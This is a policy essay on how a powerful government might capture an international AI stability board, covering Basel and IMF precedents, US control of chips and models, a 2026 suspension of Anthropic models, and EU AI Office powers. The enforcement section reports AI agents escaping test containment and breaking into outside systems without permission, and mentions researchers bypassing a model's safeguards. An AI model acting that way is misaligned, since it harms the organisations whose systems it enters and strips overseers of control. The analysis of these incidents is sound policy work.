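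Serious negotiations in the committee began only then, with the outline already fixed. Markus Lusser, vice-president of the Swiss National Bank, warned that the willingness to cooperate "could suffer damage in the long run". The smaller members did win some changes. A second, looser category of capital left room for national practices, and France secured equal treatment for loans to banks anywhere in the OECD. The committee published a draft in December 1987 and made minor revisions after consulting banks and other supervisors. The central bank governors approved the result in July 1988.

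Countries outside the OECD took no part in these talks, and the resulting rules treated them less favorably. A bank needed $8 million in capital to lend $100 million in dollars to the Brazilian government, but none to lend the same amount to the Italian government. Blom thinks this rule was less controversial because such countries were absent. Yet supervisors in more than 100 countries had adopted the accord by the late 1990s, even though it had no enforcement mechanism, as the political economist Bryce Quillin points out.

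Scholars disagree about how much the United States gained. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that it used its financial market power to make the old arrangement impossible, aiming to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. On their reading, the accord brought no joint gains. Blom agrees that American preferences largely prevailed but doubts that the United States pushed the costs onto its competitors. Officials interviewed in the 1990s denied that it had. The 45 per cent compromise also suited Japan well, because its stock market was booming and the gains helped its banks to reach the 8 per cent minimum.

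The agreed facts are enough to support premise 2. Two governments settled the main terms of a standard before most of the committee's members could influence them. They did this by working in a smaller group, writing the first draft and threatening exclusion. But the United States could not do it alone. Its first attempt failed, and its second succeeded with British help and concessions to Japan. Its main source of leverage, access to the American market, also did not depend on the committee. The committee made the result look like an international standard, which might have spread less far as a deal between two rich countries.

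### Favours at the IMF and the World Bank

The political scientist Randall Stone tried to measure how often a dominant government gets its way at the IMF, which lends to countries in financial trouble and attaches conditions such as budget cuts or bank reform. The United States had about 17 per cent of the votes there, far short of a majority.

Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, argues that international organisations run on two sets of rules: formal rules for everyday decisions, and informal rules that let the leading state take temporary control when it has an urgent interest at stake. Other members tolerate this as long as it is rare, because they would rather have the leading state inside the organisation than acting alone.

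Stone's account of how this works is relevant to any board that decides by consensus. The IMF's Executive Board almost always decides unanimously, and it can't amend a loan programme that staff have already agreed with the borrowing country. Stone thinks these two practices help the United States, although they seem to protect the staff from political interference. The managing director controls what reaches the Board, so a government that can influence the proposal beforehand doesn't need to win a vote. American officials are well placed to do this because they have a large diplomatic service and close contact with major banks, and the IMF's headquarters are in Washington. In a later study for the IMF's evaluation office, Stone noted that managers sound out opinion through informal contacts before they bring a programme to the Board.

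To test the theory, he used IMF records of loan conditions from 1992 to 2002 and measured how many policy areas each programme covered. If the United States intervenes to do favours, programmes should cover fewer areas for countries it considers important, but only when those countries badly need the money, since a borrowing government would not use up American goodwill over a minor loan. He found this pattern. In ordinary countries at ordinary times, IMF staff had wide discretion and adjusted the conditions to local circumstances.

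For the book *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone worked in the IMF's archives, interviewed its staff and executive directors, and used its records to trace how large each loan was, what conditions it carried, and what happened when a borrower broke them. He also examined five crises, in Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Russia and Argentina, and compared the IMF with the World Trade Organization and the European Union. In the EU, a few large members share informal influence and none dominates, which supports the earlier point about giving China a seat on an AI board.

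Some scholars give more weight to the IMF's formal voting rules than Stone does, but they broadly agree that countries important to the United States tend to get larger loans or easier terms. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland studied such political favours by looking at temporary members of the UN Security Council. Ten of the council's 15 seats go to countries elected for two years, which cannot be re-elected immediately. A country's vote suddenly becomes valuable to the great powers, then loses that value on a fixed date, while its economy may hardly change. If lenders treat the country better while it has the seat, politics is a likely reason.

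*Global Horse Trading* (2009) covered 191 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that temporary members of the UN Security Council were more likely to take part in IMF programmes. *Development Aid and International Politics* (2009), a companion study of 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, found that temporary members also received more World Bank projects, although their loans were no larger. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), by the same three researchers, covered 314 IMF arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008 and found that Council members had about 30 per cent fewer conditions on their loans.

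These are correlations, although the timing makes other explanations less plausible. They also can't prove that the United States, rather than several large shareholders together, was behind each favour. There are some signs of rivalry among the shareholders. Stone found that France and Britain intervened for former colonies in Africa, whereas the United States rebuffed Japan when it tried to interfere in the IMF's dealings with Indonesia and South Korea.

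An AI stability board would have no loans to hand out, so the effects could be smaller. But the United States mostly used its position at the IMF to obtain leniency for friends, and that pattern is more likely to carry over. A dominant government on an AI board might find it easier to spare an American or allied developer an awkward examination than to have the board condemn a rival's model on false grounds.

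In Stone's theory, domination also has limits. If the leading state intervenes too often, the organisation loses the credibility that made it useful, and he thinks the IMF has already lost much of its legitimacy in developing countries because of American pressure. He also expects weaker states to delegate little in fields where they have lasting conflicts of interest with the leading state. They gave the IMF a lot of freedom because its main shareholders broadly agreed about economic policy, but gave the World Trade Organization much less because conflicts over trade are lasting. If AI is more like trade, many governments would insist on a weak board from the start.

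### Markets and the threat to leave

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, puts less emphasis on how organisations work internally. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), he argues that governments with large internal markets decide whether the world gets common rules, because foreign companies cannot afford to lose customers there. When he wrote, that meant the United States and the European Union. If the two agree on a standard, they can usually get it adopted despite objections from elsewhere. If they disagree, each promotes its own standard and tries to recruit allies.

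Drezner supports this with case studies on subjects including internet governance, genetically modified food, drug patents and financial codes. After the Asian crisis of 1997 and 1998, the rich countries worked out financial codes in the Financial Stability Forum, the FSB's predecessor. They controlled the Forum, and poor countries had no place in it. The rich countries then relied on the IMF and World Bank, which had near-universal membership, to promote the codes. Drezner calls the results club standards.

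On this view, a US-led AI board could set standards for everyone only if the European Union agreed. Otherwise, the EU could keep its own rules for companies that want European customers. Market size may matter less in AI if one country also controls the models and chips, a source of influence that hardly existed in banking.

A government can also gain influence by threatening to leave. According to Stone, the United States has better alternatives to most organisations than other countries do, so its threats are more credible. If the American authorities left the FSB, the board would have no member that supervises Wall Street, whereas a small country's departure would merely be embarrassing. The United States can also move discussions to another body without leaving the first. When it shifted much of the G7's work to the larger G20, the other G7 members could do little about it, because they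 had valued the G7 for its access to Washington. But the shift also diluted American influence, because the G20 contains more governments that disagree with the United States.

### Two changes of leadership in 2002

Within a few days in April 2002, two international bodies lost leaders whom the United States wanted replaced, but the outcomes were quite different.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that countries are complying with the treaty that bans these weapons. In 2000, its member states unanimously re-elected its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. The US government later accused him of mismanagement and ill-considered initiatives. Bustani believed its real objection was to his attempt to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have opened the country to chemical weapons inspections while the US was preparing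 the case for war.

In March, an American motion of no confidence in Bustani failed in the OPCW's executive council. The United States, which paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget, then obtained a special conference of all member states. Delegates had reason to worry that it would stop paying. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, so it passed easily with the support of only about a third of the OPCW's 145 members.

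Bustani took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled the dismissal unlawful. It reasoned that if governments could end officials' terms whenever they liked, officials would be exposed to political pressure and could not be independent. It awarded Bustani lost pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in moral damages. But his successor had already been in the post for a year, and Bustani did not return. The ruling upheld his legal rights but came too late to protect the organisation from the pressure. Iraq did not join the treaty until 2009.

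The second body was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. It resembles an AI stability board more closely than the OPCW does, because it publishes findings and has no inspectors. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist, had chaired it since 1997 and spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions. In February 2001 the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have him replaced. The Bush administration later backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who won the election in April 2002 by 76 votes to Watson's 49. Many developing countries also wanted a chair from the developing world, so American support may not have decided the result.

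If the aim was to soften the report, it failed. In 2001, under Watson, the IPCC judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years, which it defined as a probability of 66 to 90 per cent. In its next report, in 2007, it raised this to "very likely", or more than 90 per cent, and called the warming of the climate "unequivocal".

The chair of the IPCC doesn't write its conclusions. About 600 authors from 40 countries worked on the 2007 volume on climate science, drawing mostly on published research, and hundreds of reviewers commented on their drafts. Replacing the chair left nearly all of these people in place. Government delegates then approved the summary line by line, by consensus. A government that wanted to weaken a sentence had to argue for the change in front of the authors and other delegations, some of which wanted it stronger.

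The drawback of line-by-line approval is that it lets every government influence the wording without replacing the chair. Later in 2007, delegates from China, Saudi Arabia and other countries pressed for softer language in the summary on the effects of climate change, and got some of it over scientists' protests. The IPCC case therefore shows that choosing an official is a weak way to control findings when many independent people write them, but not that findings are safe from governments. No one can know what the 2007 report would have contained under Watson, because the scientific evidence had grown stronger in the meantime.

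At the OPCW, replacing the director-general could matter more, because he had real discretion over which governments to approach and how hard to press them. If Bustani was right about the motive for his removal, its purpose was to prevent inspections, which did not require anyone to alter a report. An AI board whose director chose which models to examine would be vulnerable in the same way, even if an independent panel wrote every finding.

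No government could withhold the evidence on climate change from the IPCC, because researchers in dozens of countries had their own temperature records, ice cores and climate models. An AI board would be in a much weaker position if it needed one government's permission to test frontier models.

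## Control of chips, models and test results

Recent figures support premise 1 of the objection, that a few governments control most of what a board would depend on, at least for chips and models. Only the United States and China have much of either, and the United States is well ahead.

### Shares of chips, models and testers

Companies need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train and run frontier models. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running record of national shares kept by the research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. About 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself, and about 18 per cent is in the rest of the world. Epoch AI's earlier count of large chip clusters, from May 2025, put the American share at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15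 per cent, with marginal shares for Germany, Japan and France.

The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese computing as a lower bound, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly two million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million, so China would have about 12 per cent.

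Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Because the companies are American, the US government has some authority over their chips even when the data centre is in Ireland or Japan.

But the United States doesn't control the whole supply chain. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and chipmakers rely on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The EU has used this position. It joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, only after receiving informal assurances that it would not have to copy US export controls on equipment such as ASML's, according to Reiners's *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (2026). Still, chips are so scarce in 2026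 that control over their sale gives the United States more leverage than before, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026).

Control of the models is even more concentrated. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Europe's best-known developer, Mistral of France, lags behind all three.

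There seems to be no comparable count of specialist testers by country. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource, and finds that they increasingly work for private companies. Premise 1 is weaker for staff because, although a board might struggle to hire good testers, it would compete for them mainly with companies rather than the US government.

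### How far China offsets American control

China's models are better than its share of chips would suggest. In June 2026 nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to American officials that Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind" the best American ones, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run it.

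China has leverage too. In April and October 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and won compromises on tariffs from the United States, according to HIIA (2026), a Hungarian foreign-policy institute. An American government that used chips or models to punish China would have to expect similar retaliation.

But China is far behind in chipmaking. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

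No single government controls AI, but China's strength in the field would limit American influence on a board mainly if China were a member. Chinese officials could then present their own test results at meetings and dispute American findings in front of the other members. Members who rely on American models might disregard the same results if they came from outside the board.

### The order of 12 June 2026

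On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would work with officials to choose those partners. The order stated that it created no mandatory licensing.

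A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

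The government acted on a report from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. A senior White House official described the export controls to Politico as "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to Bracy. Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, had found the same flaws.

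The government did not publish the order, which cut off hundreds of millions of people. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified its probable source as a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department often sends such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security considered the breadth of this one unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the department's decision and that the law did not require them to.

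On 26 June the US government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained an extra filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the government more early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

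On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without waiting for an order, and told officials who the partners were. It released the models to the public on 9 July, after what Sam Altman called "many changes" during talks with the administration (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). The Center for American Progress concluded that the voluntary framework had become a licensing system in practice, though it accepted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate. The administration reportedly completed the framework in August without publishing it, and in early November was still refusing to release information about it (The Information, November 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

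Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers suspected the government of punishing Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. The suspicion is unproven, but it complicates the idea that a dominant government would use a board mainly to protect its own companies. A government feuding with one of its developers might welcome a damning finding from an international body, because it would look less like a vendetta than a finding of the government's own.

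### Evidence: who lets the board test a model

A board needs evidence to publish a finding, and most of the evidence about a frontier model is on the developer's computers. After a model's release, anyone with an account can test the public version. These tests are useful, but the safeguards hide some of what the underlying model can do, and customers are already using it by then. The board would need the developer's consent to test a model before release or without its safeguards. The Council on Foreign Relations found in July 2026 that companies granted this kind of access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

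The home government can overrule the developer. In the days after 12 June, Anthropic could not legally have let a Kenyan or French tester use Mythos. A board would therefore need permission from both the company and the US government to test each American model.

A refusal also affects later findings. Suppose the board reports in March that an American model is dangerous, and in June the government advises the developer against giving the board its next model. To avoid another refusal, the board's staff might word their next report more gently or examine a Chinese model instead. Other countries would find this slant hard to see, as step 4 of the objection requires.

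### Secrecy: who decides what the board may publish

Some test results are dangerous to share. If a tester finds that a model can break into a type of hospital software, criminals could learn from a detailed report which software to attack. Governments have good reason to classify such a result, which makes it illegal for people without security clearance to see it. Results about biological weapons raise the same problem.

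A board with staff from 20 countries would have trouble with classified American test results, because many of the staff would lack American clearance. The board could publish nothing, publish a summary that American officials had approved, or run its own tests if it could get access to the model.

The executive order of 2 June already works this way inside the United States. It calls for a classified process to measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count. The government may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but that provision doesn't mention foreign governments. Anthropic itself initially received only verbal evidence of the flaw that led to the withdrawal of its models.

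Secrecy also lets a government choose which test results to release. It could release the tests that clear its own companies' models and keep the others classified, and the board would be unable to tell. For a rival's models, it could release the tests they fail and keep the ones that clear them classified.

The Council on Foreign Relations worries that a proposed American testing body would become an arm of the intelligence agencies if officials were too strict. It also worries that if officials kept the body away from sensitive questions, dangerous capabilities would go unexamined, and the United States might first learn of them from an adversary. An international board would face a harder version of this choice, because any member government could leak what the board learned.

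### Conditional access: approval as a ticket

The June order left America's allies looking for assurances. The European Commission warned that controls should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and argued for less dependence on foreign technology (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the central question for national defence was the country's own AI capability (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 2026).

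German chancellor Friedrich Merz was milder. He said he hoped for close coordination with Washington and that Europe had to catch up, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

At the G7 summit that week, governments discussed giving "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The partners could be countries or companies. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* called the talks exploratory and reported no agreement. At the same summit, Dario Amodei suggested that countries cooperate, without China, on structured access to models and on trade in chips, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

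Any such scheme needs a way to decide who is trusted, and a board could provide one. Suppose a board publishes a standard for protecting frontier models from theft, and Washington announces that only countries meeting it will count as trusted partners. If Portugal's regulator thought the standard was badly designed, it would be free to reject it, as premise (c) of the reply requires, but Portuguese banks would then lose the models they use to find flaws in their software. A Portuguese minister would probably adopt the standard, even though the board had issued no orders or fines. Altman's forum would work in much the same way.

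How much power this gives the US government depends on whether the board's approval would guarantee access or only be required for it. With a guarantee, Washington would be giving up the freedom it used on 12 June, and Portugal would be safer than it is now. If Washington could still refuse for its own reasons after the board approved, Portugal would have accepted the board's rules and gained no security in return.

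American officials have so far preferred to stay free to decide who gets access to American chips and models. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington in late June to sign the Pax Silica declaration. He mainly asked for a guarantee of future access but came home without one, according to Reiners. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quoted an Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, who wanted partners to help set the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". The US programme for AI exports could also become a major part of Washington's AI diplomacy, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). If so, the US government could make another benefit conditional on a board's approval.

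Reiners thinks Europe's fear of an American "kill switch" is overblown. He says officials reacted hastily to a security report with the only tool they had, and that a government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so with less damage to its own most profitable companies. His argument is plausible for a complete shutdown, which hurt American customers as much as foreign ones, but it is less reassuring about a selective one. When Mythos began to return on 26 June, American organisations got it first, so the government can evidently favour some users over others once it has time to sort them.

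Chips give the US government similar leverage, which it has recently increased. Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models on American chips in other countries' data centres without having to import them, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The owner of a data centre in Malaysia may therefore need American permission to serve a Chinese customer, even though neither is in the United States.

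But American policy on chips has been erratic. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would scrap a Biden-era rule on AI exports, and later that year the administration relaxed controls on some Nvidia chips for China, reasoning that a shortage of them would only help Huawei. A country that adopted a board's standards to secure a supply of chips could find the terms changed a year later.

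### Open-weight models and testing institutes abroad

No government can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. A board in Geneva could run the Chinese open-weight models Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi on its own chips and publish the results without anyone's permission. A bank that lost access to Fable could switch to one of them and use a model that is a few months behind. Reiners thinks Europeans may find these models irresistible, because they are also much cheaper to run. Open-weight models weaken conditional access considerably, at least while the gap in capability remains small.

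Open-weight models would give a board only limited evidence. A board is most useful when a dangerous capability is new, and new capabilities have tended to appear first in closed American models. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. A board that could test only open-weight models would have had to wait for one of them to catch up before it could test that capability itself.

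The gap could also widen. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). Chinese developers could also stop publishing their best models, and countries that had come to rely on them would then depend on China instead.

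Testing institutes outside the United States can give other governments independent evidence about a model. In the weeks before Fable's launch, Anthropic let the UK's AI Security Institute test the model's safeguards alongside the US government. So Britain had its own evidence, which it could in principle have shared with a board. But the institute tested at Anthropic's invitation, and its work did not protect British users on 12 June. By its terms, the order also applied to the institute's British staff.

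Germany is planning an institute too. Its government's decision seems to focus on how advanced models affect German cybersecurity, although an official has since suggested a broader role, according to LawAI. If the institute mostly studies effects within Germany, it will be less able to check an American finding about, say, biological weapons.

More testing institutes would help most by making it harder for one government to keep results secret. When British testers reach a result themselves, the British government can decide whether to classify it, unless the terms of access give the developer or the American government a role in that decision. If the United States later cut off their access, the testers could still report that result to a board, but they could not test the next model.

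## Enforcement: what the EU AI Office and other regulators can do alone

According to the reply, a government would gain little by capturing an AI stability board, because the board would have no enforcement authority (premise b) and regulators could reject its findings (premise c). The EU AI Office is the most favourable case for this reply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph 2026) ranked the Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government had claimed over frontier AI, so if the Office would struggle to resist a slanted finding, most other regulators would struggle more.

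### The AI Office's powers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has bound developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, which gave developers a year to adjust.

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can require a developer to hand over the documents the law obliges developers to keep, and any further information needed to judge whether the developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

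If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Office test the model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. Systemic risk roughly means a large-scale danger from the most capable models, for example to public or economic security. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives that is separate from the proposed AI stability board. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including its source code. Draft procedural rules also covered the model's trained parameters and the computers that host it, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

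The Commission's strongest orders come under Article 93, which lets it require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall it. A developer can try to avoid this by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make binding. Recalling a model that runs on the developer's own computers would mean switching it off for European customers, but recalling an open-weight model would achieve much less once people have downloaded it.

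The legal text calls these orders requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, because 3 per cent of its turnover is only €3 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that gives misleading answers or refuses to let the Office examine a model.

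Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. A report by an international board would not count as such an evaluation, so the AI Office would have to do its own first. The Commission can restrict or recall a model without such an evaluation if that is "necessary and appropriate", but the developer could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, where the Commission would be in a weak position if its only evidence were the board's report.

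The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force by late July 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The Office's powers over general-purpose models still began on the original date.

A board's standards might gain more legal weight in Europe than its findings. The precedent is the code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary text that independent experts drafted. In August 2025 the Commission and the member states' committee confirmed the code as an adequate way for developers to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission. Christoph notes that developers who sign can expect more trust, and those who don't can expect more requests for information. If the Commission endorsed a board's test method in the same way, a developer that ignored the method would face closer scrutiny. Premise (b) would still be true,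 because the Commission would have chosen to endorse the method and could withdraw its endorsement. But a government that had shaped the method would have influenced European enforcement without giving the Office any orders.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of the developers. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30 but gives the date as 1 September. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

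Two incidents that summer gave it something more specific to ask about. In July an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model also accessed three outside organisations' systems without permission. On 11 September a reporter asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier whether the AI Act could deal with such cases. He replied that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

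By mid-October the Commission was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the Euronews story. In November the Commission asked for more information, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

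The Office had apparently gone no further by early December. It had announced no evaluation, recall or fine, so nobody yet knows whether its strongest powers work in practice. Four months is a short time for a regulator, though, and the Commission's earlier cases against social media platforms under the Digital Services Act also produced no fines in their first year. In a November letter, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with the stronger measures if necessary (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

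It is also unclear how far the Office's powers reach. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers told Euronews that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside those powers. The exemption may be narrower, since developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission while still developing them, according to the Commission's explanation of its enforcement powers. If the lawyers are right, the Office could not act on some of the most useful findings a board could publish. For example, if a board found a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, the Office would have to wait until the developer released the model in Europe.

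### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Act's scientific panel is a small working example of keeping findings separate from enforcement. Its members are independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. They serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk to the EU, or that a model is capable enough to belong in the systemic-risk category, which brings stricter duties. An alert must set out the facts and the reasons, and under a 2025 implementing regulation at least a simple majority of the panel's members must support it.

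The Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, but it doesn't have to. Recital 163, part of the Act's preamble, refers to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The drafters evidently expected the Commission to respond, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. The panel can't demand documents from a developer either. It has to ask the Commission to do so, and the Commission can refuse.

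The panel's main public contribution so far has been to supply questions for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than to issue an alert. Its members did this after a special meeting with the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every instance in which a model had broken out of its containment and explain what they had changed as a result. This is the division of labour that the reply describes, with experts who know what to ask and an Office that has the power to demand an answer.

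The panel has a stronger formal link to the Office than an AI stability board would have. The Act specifies where an alert comes from, what it must contain and which powers it can lead to, whereas no article obliges the Office even to acknowledge a report from an international board. However, the Commission chooses the panel's members and receives their alerts. A Commission that wanted to be lenient with a certain developer could choose experts accordingly, which it could not do with an outside board.

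A board's finding could still reach the Office through the panel, since an alert may include information that the panel gathered on its own initiative. A panel member could read the finding and persuade a majority to turn it into an alert. If the finding was slanted, the panel's specialists would have a chance to notice before the Office acted on it, a protection that few countries outside the EU have.

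### One finding in four jurisdictions

Suppose an American company sells a frontier model called Heron in most of the world, but not in China, where the leading American developers do not offer their models. An AI stability board publishes a finding that Heron can break into banks' computer systems on its own. The board can do nothing more, so what happens next depends on who reads the report.

**The European Union.** Within days, the AI Office could ask the developer how it had tested Heron for cyberattack risks and what safeguards it had added. If the answers were poor, the Office could consult the member states' committee and run its own evaluation, perhaps with members of the scientific panel. Depending on the result, the Commission could order the developer to improve Heron's filter against hacking requests or withdraw Heron from the European market, and could fine the developer if it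 refused.

Germany's or Spain's AI authority could not take these steps. National authorities supervise AI systems, such as a lending tool built on Heron, but only the Commission has authority over the general-purpose models themselves (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, for the European Parliament's research service). Bank supervisors could act under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 and lets them make banks test their defences and fix the weaknesses. They might protect Spanish depositors sooner than the AI Office could, even without knowing much about AI.

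**The United States** has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and no agency has a general power to recall a dangerous model. The Commerce Department could use export controls to cut off foreign users, as it did with Anthropic's models in June, but those controls are poorly suited to stopping an American hacker in Ohio. The Federal Trade Commission could act if the developer had deceived its customers about Heron's safety. Bank regulators could order American banks to strengthen their systems.

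California could do a little more, because a state law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a capability found in a test before anyone is harmed would probably not count as an incident. A bill that senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026 would create a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. That board would be a national regulator with the enforcement authority that an AI stability board lacks.

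The American government could put pressure on the developer even without a statute. If officials called, the developer would remember what happened to Anthropic and might withdraw Heron the same evening. But a customer abroad could not appeal or find out what legal standard the officials had applied.

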